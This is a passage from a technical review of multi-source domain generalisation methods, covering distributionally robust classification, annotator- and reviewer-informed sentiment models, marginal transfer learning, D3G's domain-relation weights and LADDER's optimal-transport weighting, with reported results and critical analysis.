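*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) extends Wang and colleagues' approach to classification, again with a target rule that mixes the sources' rules. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine shared and separate components. They learn features from all the source data, fit a classifier to each source on those features, and use mixtures of the classifiers' predictions as provisional labels for the target's inputs. They then train a final shared classifier on the least favourable mixture, with small shifts in the features to allow for scarce target inputs.

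The tests used images in which an irrelevant attribute usually goes with the label, such as the background in photographs of birds (Waterbirds) or gender in portraits (CelebA). The goal was high accuracy on the rarest combination of label and attribute. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | ERM | Group DRO | Kim and colleagues | Kim and colleagues, tuned without target labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
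| Waterbirds | 48.4 | 61.4 | 87.3 | 83.3 |
| CelebA | 35.5 | 63.0 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

The gains on the first two sets are large but hard to interpret. The target is a single combination, so all its images have the same label, and a classifier that always gave that label would be 100% accurate. Group DRO also had no access to the target images. The ten "sources" were random samples from one source, so their labelling rules probably differed little, and the worst-case mixing may explain only a small part of the gain.

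On Colored MNIST, every method without target labels fails, while group DRO with labelled target data reaches 73.1% accuracy. If all the source classifiers rely on colour in the same way, no mixture of them will work on digits whose colours are reversed.

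## Annotators and reviewers: one model that is told the domain

Worst-case weights suit a learner that has no evidence about which group's rule the target follows. When there is some evidence, a domain-informed model can use it directly. Zhu and colleagues tested this on text that people label differently. In one of their data sets, five people rated the sentiment of the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. A pooled model gives one answer per sentence, so it is wrong for at least three of the five. A domain-informed model also receives facts about each person, such as age, and can give different answers for different people.

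Each annotator is a domain in this setting. The annotators read similar sentences but disagree about the labels, so the shift is mostly concept shift.

### What knowing the domain is worth

The lowest achievable error depends on what the predictor receives. Call it R_pool if the predictor receives only the input x, R_informed if it also receives the metadata m, and R_full if it knows the domain exactly. Then

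R_pool ≥ R_informed ≥ R_full

Both inequalities hold because a predictor can ignore extra information. The second also requires that the metadata add no information about the label once the domain is known, which is true of fixed facts about an annotator. (Zhu and colleagues print the first inequality backwards in one place, but their Proposition 1 states it correctly.) With limited data, a fitted informed model can still do worse than a pooled one.

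For example, suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, which tend to give each sentence opposite labels. Each annotator gives their type's usual label with probability 0.9. The table shows the lowest achievable errors for metadata of different quality.

| How often the metadata indicate the right type | Pooled | Informed | Full knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (no information) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
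| 75% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With perfect metadata, the gain over pooling is 0.4. This matches the lower bound from the discussion of image benchmarks, because the two ideal classifiers disagree on half the examples, with a margin of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

That bound requires knowing where the pooled classifier goes wrong. Zhu and colleagues also give a guarantee that depends only on how much the informed predictions vary. Let γ be a margin that the informed classifier reaches for every input and every value of the metadata. Let ε be the probability that its best labels differ for two independent draws of the metadata, given the same input. Then

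R_pool − R_informed ≥ γε/2

In the example γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 0.2, half the real one.

The factor of 2 comes from a bound on how often two random annotators differ. For a given sentence, let πₖ be the share of annotators for whom label k is best. If the pooled classifier picks label j, it disagrees with the informed classifier for a share 1 − πⱼ of annotators. Two random annotators differ with probability 1 − Σₖπₖ², which is at most 1 − πⱼ² = (1 + πⱼ)(1 − πⱼ), and so at most 2(1 − πⱼ). The pooled classifier therefore disagrees with the informed one at least ε/2 of the time, and each disagreement loses at least γ. The guarantee is nearly exact when few annotators differ from the majority. If only 10% of annotators belong to the second type, the real gain is 0.08 and the guarantee is 0.072.

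If annotators with the same profile split evenly on a single sentence, γ is zero and the guarantee is vacuous. The bound that uses the average margin is more useful for real data.

As with images, metadata cannot reduce the error if they leave the best label unchanged, even if they are related to the labelling rule. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger and older annotators, and 20% of the younger ones and 40% of the older ones belong to the second type. The first type is the majority in both groups, so the best label for a sentence does not depend on age, and the error is 34% whether or not the model is told the annotator's age. Knowing the age would improve the model's estimated probabilities, but not its share of correct labels.

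### The sentiment experiment

Zhu and colleagues took their first data set from research on age bias in sentiment analysis. Annotators rated sentences from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The metadata are twelve facts about the annotator, including age, income, politics and where they grew up. The researchers appended these facts as text to the sentence and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on the combination. They also trained simple classifiers on features from two other language models without changing those models. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

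| Model | Sentence only | Sentence and profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 49.1 | 90.5 |
| English features, linear classifier | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| English features, small network | 55.1 | 78.5 |
| Multilingual features, linear classifier | 43.1 | 43.9 |
| Multilingual features, small network | 53.9 | 83.4 |

No other method that ignores the annotator did better than pooling. Group DRO tied with it at 49.1%, and CORAL reached 48.4%.

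The linear classifiers gained less than one point from the profiles. As on PACS, they can use a profile only to shift each label's score, which corrects for people who are generally harsh or generous. The small networks gained 23 and 30 points, so nearly all the useful information lies in combinations of person and sentence. For instance, an older annotator might react differently from a younger one only to sentences about ageing. But a network that had memorised how particular people labelled particular sentences would produce the same pattern.

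The 41-point gain is suspiciously large. Zhu and colleagues put the disagreement among annotators at about 40%, which could mean the share of sentences with any disagreement, the share of labels that differ from the most common one, or the share of pairs of labels that differ. In each case, a pooled model that always predicted each sentence's most common label would be right roughly 60% of the time or more. If the figure holds for the test sentences, even perfect knowledge of the annotator could add only about 40 points to the best pooled model, so some of the measured gain must come from the pooled BERT falling well short of what a pooled model can do. A profile contains no information about the sentence, so it is hard to see how adding one would make up that shortfall on unfamiliar sentences.

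One possible explanation is that some annotators may appear in both the training and test data. The sentences themselves should not recur, since the training sentences are tweets from Sentiment140 and the test sentences are from blog posts about age. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the 878 test annotators are among the 1,481 training annotators. They report 59,235 training sentences, which is probably the number of labels, since it comes to almost exactly 40 per annotator. The 1,419 test items come to only 1.6 per annotator. That looks more like a few extra sentences given to existing annotators than a separate recruitment, though this is a guess.

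If the annotators do recur, the experiment does not measure domain generalisation. Twelve facts are often enough to single out one person among 1,481, so the network could use the profile to identify each annotator and learn that person's habits from 40 labels. The difference between 49.1% and 90.5% would then reflect R_pool − R_full more than R_pool − R_informed, and the gain might be much smaller for a new annotator with an unfamiliar profile.

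Even this does not fully explain the result. AnnEmb, an earlier method by Deng and colleagues that learns a representation of each annotator, reached only 64.6%. An annotator's identity is at least as informative as a profile, so a 26-point advantage for profiles is odd. The experiment shows that a pooled model predicts individual labels badly when people disagree, but we can't reliably estimate the gain for new annotators from the 90.5% score. That would require a test where both the annotators and the sentences are new.

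### Amazon reviewers

The second experiment does use new people. The task is to predict an Amazon review's star rating, from 1 to 5, from its text. Each reviewer is a domain, with 1,252 reviewers in the training data and 1,334 others in the test data. There are no profiles, so Zhu and colleagues used 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, as metadata. These could show, for example, that a reviewer usually gushes, so "works fine" may mean three stars rather than five.

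A fine-tuned language model that accepts long texts averaged 72.2% accuracy in its pooled version and 73.4% in its informed version. This 1.2-point gain is only slightly larger than the pooled version's reported uncertainty of 1.1 points over three runs. But the informed classifier was also ahead in all four comparisons that used frozen features, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

Zhu and colleagues also report the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, who is harder to predict than 90% of the others. That accuracy rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. The test set has 100,050 reviews, 75 for each reviewer, so the gain is one more correct prediction for that reviewer.

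A gain of about one point could mean that reviewers rarely differ enough to change the most likely rating. It could also mean that they differ a lot but their writing reveals little about how they rate. One could test which is true by giving a model each training reviewer's identity and testing it on other reviews by the same people. A large gain would show that the labelling rules differ and that the unlabelled reviews reveal little about them. If the gain were small, better metadata would not help much either.

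### Where the idea comes from

Using a domain's unlabelled inputs as metadata goes back to *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), in which Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed it for the blood-cell problem. Their predictor has two arguments, the cell x and the distribution P of all the patient's cells, so it uses the whole sample, as the pathologist does. They later named this approach *marginal transfer learning*, after the marginal distribution, which is the distribution of the inputs alone.

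Their method uses kernels, which are functions that measure similarity. One kernel, k_X, compares two cells. Another, k_P, compares two patients by turning each patient's cells into a smoothed density and measuring how far apart the densities are. The prediction for cell x in a new patient with distribution P is

f(P, x) = Σᵢ k_P(Pᵢ, P) · gᵢ(x), where gᵢ(x) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ k_X(xᵢⱼ, x)

Here xᵢⱼ is the j-th labelled cell of training patient i, and the coefficients αᵢⱼ are learned in training. The function gᵢ depends only on patient i's cells, so the domain-informed model amounts to one function per source domain, with more weight on the sources whose inputs resemble the target's. Unlike a combination of separate models, it fits all the functions jointly, so each can make up for errors in the others, and the weights need not add up to one.

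The same formula covers pooling and separate fitting. Suppose k_P is 1 when a patient is compared with itself and a constant τ for any two different patients. Setting τ = 1 pools the data, and setting τ = 0 fits each patient separately. For a new patient, every source patient gets the same weight τ, so a small τ is nearly the same as averaging separate classifiers equally. Blanchard, Lee and Scott trained on 1,000 cells from each of ten patients and report these error rates in percent.

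| Similarity between patients | New cells, same ten patients | 25 new patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ = 0.01 (nearly separate) | 1.59 | 2.64 |
| τ = 0.5 | 1.34 | 2.36 |
| τ = 1 (pooled) | 1.41 | 2.32 |
| Measured from the cells | 1.32 | 2.29 |

Partly separate fitting (τ = 0.5) beats pooling for patients in the training data but not for new ones. Averaging nearly separate classifiers with equal weights does worst in both columns. Measuring similarity from the cells does best, but for new patients it beats pooling by only three cells in 10,000.

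The later paper by Blanchard and colleagues has more tests. They simulated tasks in which the points fill a tilted ellipse and each point's label depends on which side of the long axis it falls. The tilt varies between tasks over a range of 90 degrees and can be inferred from the unlabelled points. Marginal transfer learning improved with more tasks and more points per task, while pooling did no better than guessing. But the long axis is never more than 45 degrees from vertical, so using the same vertical line for every task should beat guessing. That line would misclassify only about a quarter of the points if the ellipses were three times as long as they are wide. Either the ellipses were very thin or the pooled model was poorly fitted.

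Marginal transfer learning also beat pooling on three more realistic problems. One was to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings of 42 patients, with seven patients held out. Another, which used simulated launches, was to identify which of two newly launched satellites had sent a radio signal. The third was the blood cell problem again, where marginal transfer learning had the lower error in nearly all settings.

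In theory, marginal transfer learning approaches R_informed as the data grow, without any assumption about how the domains differ. How far R_informed falls below R_pool depends on how much the input distribution reveals about the labelling rule. Blanchard and colleagues show that R_informed equals R_full if the input distribution determines the rule. If the two are unrelated, the method does no better than pooling. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of domains, because each domain is only one example of how a rule goes with an input distribution, so twenty clinics provide twenty examples regardless of how many patients each has.

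### Learning the rule as an output

Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023), in *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression*, instead start from separate models, fitting one regression per source domain with settings chosen for that domain. A second regression then learns a linear map from each domain's input distribution to its fitted function fᵢ. Applying this map to the target's unlabelled inputs gives a prediction rule for the target.

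The second regression is a form of ridge regression, so its predictions are linear in the outcomes it was trained on. Its prediction for a new domain is therefore w₁f₁(x) + … + w_N f_N(x), with weights that depend on the input distributions but not on x. This reweights separate models, except that the weights can be negative and need not add up to one, so the combined rule can lie outside the range of the source rules. Suppose one clinic has an average marker of 10 and a slope of 1, and another has an average of 20 and a slope of 2. For a new clinic with an average of 30, weights of −1 and 2 give a slope of 3, which no ordinary average of the two slopes could produce. The extrapolation fails if the slope stops rising with the average marker.

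The approach extends marginal transfer learning by letting each domain have its own kind of function, whereas the earlier method uses one cell kernel for all domains. It also has a proven convergence rate, which Holzleitner and colleagues believe is the first in this setting. The excess error shrinks at a rate between 1/√N and 1/N, where N is the number of domains. More data per domain reduces only part of the constant factor. The proof assumes that the errors of the separate regressions average to zero across domains, which is doubtful because ridge regression systematically shrinks its estimates.

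They tested the method on 100 simulated domains with 100 points each, in which the curve to be learned depends on the domain's average input. On 20 new domains, its mean squared error was 0.0029, compared with 0.0042 for pooling and 0.0008 for a lower bound from regressions fitted to each domain's own labels. Reweighting the separate models closed almost 40% of the gap between pooling and the lower bound. Marginal transfer learning did no better than pooling, even after extensive tuning and even though a domain's inputs determine its curve. Its theoretical guarantee is evidently of little use for samples of this size. But the example has only one input variable, and the implementation stores each function on a grid of 1,000 points. An equally fine grid for ten variables would need 10^30 points.

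### When metadata do not help

A learner can check some of the requirements in advance. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, prove that a set of unlabelled inputs can improve predictions only if two conditions hold:

- The set reveals more about the domain than the single input x does.
- Knowing the domain changes the label probabilities for a given x.

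They test the first condition by training one model to predict the domain from a single input and another to predict it from a set of inputs. They test the second by comparing a pooled model with one that receives the true domain. Both tests need only the source data, but both require good enough models. A weak model may fail to use helpful information, or may gain from the domain only because the model is misspecified.

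The context brought no benefit on PACS or Office-Home. On PACS, one picture is almost always enough to identify the style, and telling the classifier the style does not improve its predictions. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles, the style is easier to identify from a set of pictures than from one, but knowing it does not improve the predictions either.

The two conditions are sufficient if the set identifies the domain completely, but not in general. For example, a reviewer's other reviews might show an interest in gardening tools but not how strictly the person rates. Those reviews would narrow down who the reviewer is without improving the predicted rating.

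Metadata can also take values outside the range of the source domains. Müller and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, treating each season as a domain and leaving out winter. In the three known seasons, the mean squared error was 2.09 with context and 2.21 without. In winter it rose to 5.7 and 6.08, so the context did little to prevent the increase. The context was useful for detecting that winter was different. By measuring how far a set of inputs was from the training sets, they could separate winter from the other seasons perfectly, whereas with single inputs they did little better than chance.

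A learner can use such a warning to switch to a safer model. Müller and colleagues tried this on Colored MNIST, with the reversed domain as the target. The reversal is hard to detect from a single digit but easier to detect from a set, because colour agrees with the digit's shape for 70% and 65% of images in the two source domains and only 30% in the reversed one. Their system used the pooled model in familiar domains and a model that ignores colour in unfamiliar ones. It was 84.1% accurate in the source domains and 73.1% in the reversed domain, where the pooled model alone was 10.2% accurate. When the system used single images to detect unfamiliar domains, its accuracy in the reversed domain fell to 14.0%.

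Müller and colleagues took the colour-blind model as given, so the experiment tests only the switch. The unlabelled digits show that the link between colour and shape has reversed, but neither source domain contains such a reversal for a model to learn from. A domain-informed model would have to extrapolate from 70% and 65% to 30%, so ignoring the colour is the more cautious choice.

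## Temperature, land use and protein binding: weights from known relations between domains

Metadata can also set the weights of separate predictors, instead of going into a shared model as an extra input. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a method called D3G that does this, in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*. One of their applications is drug discovery, where each protein is a domain and the task is to predict whether a molecule binds to it. Binding tests are expensive, and a protein that researchers have only just linked to a disease may have no test results. But databases record which proteins it interacts with, and D3G gives more weight to the predictors for those proteins.

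### From metadata to a prediction

D3G computes shared features e(x) for every input x and gives each source domain d its own head, h_d, so the domain's predictor is f_d(x) = h_d(e(x)).

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is each head's average loss on its own domain's examples. The second, the *consistency loss*, leaves that head out and scores a weighted average of the other heads on the same examples:

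loss( Σ_{j≠d} a_dj f_j(x) / Σ_{j≠d} a_dj , y )

Here a_dj is the strength of the relation between domains d and j. The consistency loss simulates test time, when the target domain has no head and the heads of other domains have to make the prediction. But the other heads also learn from that domain's labels, so it differs from a test on a held-out domain. Each head therefore fits its own domain and, with less weight, related domains. This helps domains with few examples but makes the heads less separate. Yao and colleagues gave the consistency loss half the weight of the first loss in all their experiments.

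Each relation has a fixed part and a learned part. The fixed part comes directly from the metadata. For two US states it is 1 if they share a border and 0 if they don't, and for two proteins it is a published interaction score. The learned part comes from a small network, g, which turns the metadata m of each domain into a vector. The relation is the average cosine similarity of two such vectors under R different weightings:

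learned a_ij = (1/R) Σ_r cos(w_r ⊙ g(m_i), w_r ⊙ g(m_j))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so each w_r can emphasise different properties of the domains. Only the consistency loss trains g and the w_r, because the first loss does not involve the relations. The final relation is β times the fixed part plus 1 − β times the learned part, where β is 0.8 or 0.5 depending on the data set. For a target t, D3G then predicts

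ŷ = Σ_d a_dt f_d(x) / Σ_d a_dt

For example, suppose a new clinic's district borders clinic A's district but not B's or C's, and the learned relations are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. With β = 0.8, the combined relations are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so A's head gets 90% of the weight and B's gets 10%. With β = 0.5, A's head gets 75% and B's gets 25%. If the new clinic's district bordered none of the three, the fixed relations would all be 0 and the learned ones alone would set the weights, whatever the value of β.

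### Similar domains, similar rules

D3G relies on the assumption that similar domains have similar prediction functions. In the theory, each domain has a position Z in a cube with r dimensions and sides of length 1, and the outputs of two true heads never differ by more than a constant G times the distance between their domains:

|h_i − h_j| ≤ G · ‖Z_i − Z_j‖

The earlier smoker example satisfies this assumption exactly. If Z is the share of smokers among a clinic's high-marker patients, their disease rate is 20% + 60% · Z. Two clinics whose shares differ by 0.1 have rates 6 percentage points apart, so G is 0.6. Geographic distance would work less well as metadata if a city with few smokers lies next to a district with many. Jiang and colleagues make the same kind of assumption, but they measure the distance between domains from unlabelled inputs.

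Even under the assumption, some sources must be close to the target, and how close depends on how much data there is.

### The bandwidth trade-off

For their main theorem, Yao and colleagues simplify the weights. A source gets a weight of 1 if it lies within a distance B of the target, called the bandwidth, and 0 otherwise. Up to a constant factor, the excess loss compared with the target's true function is then at most

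B + √( (C/n) / (N · B^r) )

where N is the number of source domains, n is the number of examples in the smallest of them, and C measures the complexity of the heads.

The first term is the mismatch. Every source within the bandwidth has a function that differs from the target's by at most G · B, so their average does too. The second term is the sampling noise. Each fitted head has a mean squared error of about C/n, and averaging the roughly N · B^r heads within the bandwidth divides that error by their number. This holds only if the heads' errors are unrelated and average to zero, which the stated assumptions don't guarantee. Heads that share features may well err in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a common error.

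A wider bandwidth increases the mismatch and reduces the noise. Setting the two terms equal gives B^(r+2) = C/(nN), so the best bandwidth is of the order

B = (C/(nN))^(1/(r+2))

At this bandwidth the bound is also of order B. With nN/C = 10,000, B is about 0.05 if one number describes each domain (r = 1) and about 0.32 if six numbers do (r = 6). Halving B takes 8 times as much data in the first case and 256 times as much in the second. Describing each domain by more numbers can therefore make the weights worse, unless only a few of the numbers matter and the learner can identify them.

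The formula treats more domains and more examples per domain as interchangeable, which is misleading when there are few domains. The proof also has a term for the case where no source domain lies within the bandwidth. Yao and colleagues bound this term by 1/(N · B^r), which does not shrink as n grows, but they leave the term out of the final result.

Suppose the figure of 10,000 comes from twenty clinics with n/C = 500 each, and the target is not near an edge of the cube. For r = 1, the chance that none of the twenty lies within the bandwidth is about 14%. For r = 6, the chance is 90%, because a ball with a radius of 0.32 fills only 0.5% of the cube. The radius would have to be about 0.46 for the ball to contain one clinic on average. More patients per clinic would reduce the noise in each head but would not bring any clinic closer to the target.

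### Accurate, noisy and wrong relations

Yao and colleagues also prove that weights based on accurate relations have a lower worst-case error than equal weights over all functions that satisfy the similarity assumption. In the example used for the proof, each domain's function is a slope times a standard normal feature, and the slopes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Equal averaging always gives a slope of about 1/2, so its mean squared error stays at 1/12, however many domains and examples there are. With weights based on accurate relations, the error shrinks towards zero.

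The result therefore assumes that the relations are accurate. To show the effect of inaccurate relations in the same example, the table gives the error with unlimited data for a target with slope s.

| Where the weight goes | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Sources with slopes close to s | 0 |
| All sources equally | 0.083 |
| One source at random | 0.167 |
| Sources with slopes close to 1 − s | 0.333 |

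Weighting sources by metadata unrelated to the slope can produce twice the error of equal averaging, because it relies on a few arbitrary sources instead of averaging over many. If the metadata point to the wrong sources, the error can be four times that of equal averaging.

Weights based on accurate relations between domains can still predict worse than equal weights when data are limited. With twenty sources, averaging only the four nearest gives a quarter of a single head's noise variance, compared with a twentieth for averaging all of them equally. Equal averaging is then better if each fitted slope has a standard error above about 0.65, which is large for slopes between 0 and 1. Like the transition point between merging and averaging medical studies, the better choice depends on how the differences between domains compare with the noise in a single domain's estimate.

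The proposition compares two ways of weighting separate heads and does not cover shared models. In the example, a domain-informed model given each domain's position could also avoid all errors by learning the product of position and feature.

### A toy task with rotating rules

The first experiment used 15 simulated domains, five each for training, validation and testing. Each domain has a random key point in the plane, with 50 positive examples scattered around it and 50 negative examples around the point on the opposite side of the origin. The best boundary is the line through the origin perpendicular to the key point's direction, so the labelling rule rotates from domain to domain. Each domain's metadata is the angle of its key point. For a target domain at 0 degrees, the boundaries from training domains at +30 and −30 degrees are both tilted, but their average is correct.

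D3G was 77.5% accurate on the test domains. The best rival method, DDN, which tries to separate shared features from domain-specific ones, reached 66.2%. ERM reached 44.0%, which is worse than guessing. D3G failed mainly on test domains with no training domain nearby, as the theory predicts. There were only five training and five test domains, so the size of D3G's lead depends heavily on where the key points happened to be.

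### Temperatures, satellite images and proteins

Yao and colleagues then used three real data sets:

- The temperature data cover the 48 contiguous US states from 2008 to 2019. The task is to predict the next six months' average temperatures from the previous six. Each state is a domain, and the models learn from the 24 northern states and predict in the south, or learn from the 24 eastern states and predict in the west.
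- In the land-use data, the task is to name the type of building or land use in a satellite image. One version has 18 Asian countries and territories, eight of them for training, and connects those in the same part of Asia. The other covers the world and also includes a shift over time.
- The protein data record which molecules bind to which proteins. The larger version has 87,908 examples from 140 proteins, with 92 proteins for training and 29 for testing. The smaller has 58,823 examples from 121 proteins.

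The table compares D3G with ERM and with the best of the other 23 methods on each task. The land use score is accuracy in the worst test region. The protein score is AUC, the percentage chance that a model rates a binding pair higher than a non-binding one.

| Task | ERM | Best rival | D3G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature, north to south (squared error) | 0.445 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Temperature, east to west (squared error) | 0.328 | 0.262 | 0.236 |
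| Land use, Asia (accuracy) | 26.05 | 26.99 | 28.12 |
| Land use, world (accuracy) | 34.87 | 37.64 | 39.47 |
| Protein binding, larger set (AUC) | 74.11 | 75.42 | 78.67 |
| Protein binding, smaller set (AUC) | 71.91 | 73.57 | 77.24 |

D3G scores best on all six tasks, with an average relative lead of 6% over the best rival. The paper's introduction gives an average improvement of 10.6%, which may come from a different comparison. The protein results are the most convincing, because the gains of 4.6 and 5.3 points over ERM are many times the variation between training runs. On Asian land use, the gain of 2.1 points is smaller than the standard deviation of ERM's score, 3.8 points over three runs.

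All the rival methods received the metadata as extra input features, so the ERM baseline is a domain-informed model and the experiments include no pooled model. The comparison is harder for D3G if the metadata helped the baseline, but the metadata may have hurt it. In the north-to-south task, most of the test states lie further south than any training state, so the baseline has to extrapolate to unfamiliar latitudes. A weighted average of heads with positive weights, by contrast, always stays within the range of the heads' predictions.

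Shared borders can't determine the weights for Florida, which borders only Georgia and Alabama, both in the southern half. Its fixed relation to every training state is 0, so its weights come entirely from the learned relations. Yao and colleagues also took their validation states from the south. This let them choose settings that work in the target region, which a learner without southern labels could not do.

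Separate predictors did not help by themselves. On both temperature tasks, three of the other methods that learn domain-specific models had larger errors than ERM, by 21 to 36% going south and 42 to 83% going west. One of them was the set of confidence-weighted heads that Zhang and colleagues had tested on PACS. (Its results and those of another method, LLE, change places between the main table and the appendix, but both were worse than ERM.)

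Adding the fixed relations to these three methods reduced their temperature errors, but the errors stayed higher than ERM's. It also raised their AUC on the larger protein set by about 2 points, to between 76.3 and 76.9. The known relations therefore also help methods other than D3G.

### Which parts of the method help

D3G differs from ERM in several ways, so Yao and colleagues also tested versions with different relations. The full results are in their appendix.

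| Version | Land use, Asia | Land use, world | Proteins, larger set | Proteins, smaller set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM with metadata | 26.05 | 34.87 | 74.11 | 71.91 |
| Separate heads, equal averaging | 26.93 | 35.32 | 76.17 | 73.38 |
| Fixed relations only | 27.43 | 39.37 | 77.66 | 76.59 |
| Learned relations only | 21.18 | 36.41 | 77.09 | 75.57 |
| Fixed and learned relations | 28.12 | 39.47 | 78.67 | 77.24 |

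Replacing equal weights with fixed relations accounts for most of the total gain on world land use (4.1 of 4.6 points) and on the smaller protein set (3.2 of 5.3). On the larger protein set, the step from ERM to equally weighted heads contributes the most, 2.1 of 4.6 points. Some of that gain may come from training the heads to predict for one another's domains. Yao and colleagues found that the consistency loss improved the version with fixed relations, but they did not test it with equal averaging. Combining the learned relations with the fixed ones adds at most one point on any task.

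Learned relations alone did worse than equal averaging on Asian land use, by almost 6 points, but beat it on the other three tasks by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Yao and colleagues' full table therefore supports their conclusion that relations are hard to learn without a fixed starting point only for Asia. The number of training domains probably explains the difference, because the eight Asian countries form only 28 pairs from which to learn what makes two domains similar, compared with 4,186 pairs for the 92 proteins.

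Their illustration of the learned relations is also less persuasive because it comes from the Asian data, the data set on which those relations were least reliable. They report that D3G weakened Turkey's relation to Syria and Saudi Arabia, and they attribute this to European influence on Turkish architecture, which may be the right explanation.

In a further test of how much the domains should share, each source had its own feature network as well as its own head. Scores fell by 2.6 to 4.5 points on all four tasks, and on Asian land use they fell below ERM's. As Zhang and colleagues found with coloured digits, separating the domains only in the last layer helps more than separating them throughout the network.

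In the other, Yao and colleagues trained a single shared model on all the sources with ERM, then fine-tuned it on the same data with more weight on examples from domains related to the target.

| Method | Land use, Asia | Land use, world | Proteins, larger set | Proteins, smaller set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM with metadata | 26.05 | 34.87 | 74.11 | 71.91 |
| Fine-tuning on related domains | 27.03 | 36.39 | 76.31 | 74.30 |
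| D3G | 28.12 | 39.47 | 78.67 | 77.24 |

Fine-tuning improved on ERM by a third to a half as much as D3G did. Yao and colleagues suggest that separate heads capture domain-specific information better. But D3G also used the consistency loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate heads. Fine-tuning also requires a new training run for every target, while D3G only needs new weights.

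Without metadata, they computed the relations from the data themselves. This version kept 54 to 64% of the gain over ERM.

### Later tests by other groups

Zhu and colleagues tested D3G in their experiments on annotators and reviewers. On the sentiment labels, D3G was 54.2% accurate, compared with 49.1% for pooling and 90.5% for the domain-informed model. On the Amazon reviews it was 71.8% accurate, below pooling at 72.2% and the domain-informed model at 73.4%.

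They suggest that D3G is less robust when there are many domains with few labels each. The sentiment data have 1,481 annotators with about 40 labels each, which is little data for training a head. D3G's weighting may add to the problem, because it divides each relation by the sum of all the relations, and relations based on cosines cannot exceed 1. If one head matches perfectly, with a relation of 1, and the other 1,480 average 0.1, the matching head gets less than 1% of the weight. The prediction is then close to an equal average even though the relations are informative. Using only the nearest sources, as in the theorem, would avoid this.

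The 1.6-point difference on the reviews is a better guide to how far D3G falls behind on unseen domains, because the 90.5% may not hold for new annotators.

In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) tested D3G on four sets of images with known locations. They grouped the images by continent for land use, by urban or rural area for wealth estimates and for Flickr photographs, and by 14 biomes, such as tundra and desert, for species recognition. All these groups also occur in the training data, in different proportions, so the experiments test how well the methods predict for rare or difficult groups rather than for unseen domains.

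Crasto and Rolf also replaced the group's metadata with features that a pre-trained network computed from each image's coordinates. They used these features either to compute D3G's weights or as extra inputs to a single shared classifier. The table shows the results in the worst group, measured by the correlation between predicted and true values for wealth and by percent accuracy for the others.

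| Task | ERM without location | D3G with group metadata | D3G with coordinates | Shared classifier with coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land use | 47.6 | 50.4 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
| Wealth | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Species | 53.1 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| Flickr photographs | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.2 | 49.2 |

The land-use results support Yao and colleagues. D3G beat ERM there even with a much stronger image network than theirs, and more precise location information improved D3G further. On the other three tasks, the shared classifier with coordinates did better than either version of D3G.

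The wealth data have only two groups, urban and rural. When D3G's consistency loss leaves out the urban head, the rural head gets all the weight, however strong or weak the relation between the groups is. The loss therefore pushes each head to fit both groups without helping D3G learn how the groups are related.

When D3G predicts species, the coordinates can affect the prediction only through the weights of its 14 heads, one per biome. Two forests on different continents can share a biome but few species, and no mixture of biome heads can separate them by location. The shared classifier can use the photograph's location to raise or lower each species' score directly. It also has only 19 million trainable parameters, compared with 234 million for D3G, because each of D3G's heads needs its own weights for all 8,142 species.

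## Satellite years and camera traps: weights from unlabelled target data

D3G needs metadata that show which domains are related, and often nobody has recorded any. An ecologist who installs a camera trap at a new site may soon have thousands of photographs, but no labels and no notes on how the site compares with earlier ones. LADDER, the method of Jiang and colleagues, computes the weights from the photographs. The method relies on the assumption that domains with a similar style, such as a similar habitat, have similar labelling rules.

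### From unlabelled images to weights

LADDER first trains two image encoders on all the source domains. The content encoder learns features that predict the label and is penalized if those features also reveal the domain. The style encoder learns features that predict the domain. LADDER then freezes both encoders and fits one linear classifier per source domain to the content features. It also stores the style features of up to 1,024 images from each source to summarize that source's style.

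For a target domain, LADDER computes the style features of the unlabelled images and measures their *optimal-transport distance* from each stored summary. This is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. Suppose style is a single number that is −1 or 1 equally often in a source domain, and −3 or 3 equally often in the target. Each point must move 2, so the distance is 2. Comparing the averages would not reveal this difference, because both are zero.

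The K nearest sources then get weights that fall with their distance d_k:

w_k = exp(−d_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−d_j/τ)

The sum runs over the K nearest sources, and all other sources get a weight of zero. The constant τ sets how sharply the weights fall with distance. With distances of 1, 1.5 and 2, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9% if τ is 0.5, but 37%, 33% and 30% if τ is 5. LADDER averages the classifiers' scores with these weights. Because the classifiers are linear, the result is a single linear classifier for the target, built without target labels.

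### The three parts of the error bound

Jiang and colleagues bound the error in the coefficients of this combined classifier. Leaving out constants, the expected error is at most

√((p + log E)/n) + S + (K/E)^(1/d)

E is the number of sources, n the number of labelled examples in the smallest source, and p the number of free coefficients in each classifier. S is the error from estimating the style summaries, and d is the number of dimensions in which the domains' styles vary. The excess loss in the target grows with the square of this sum.

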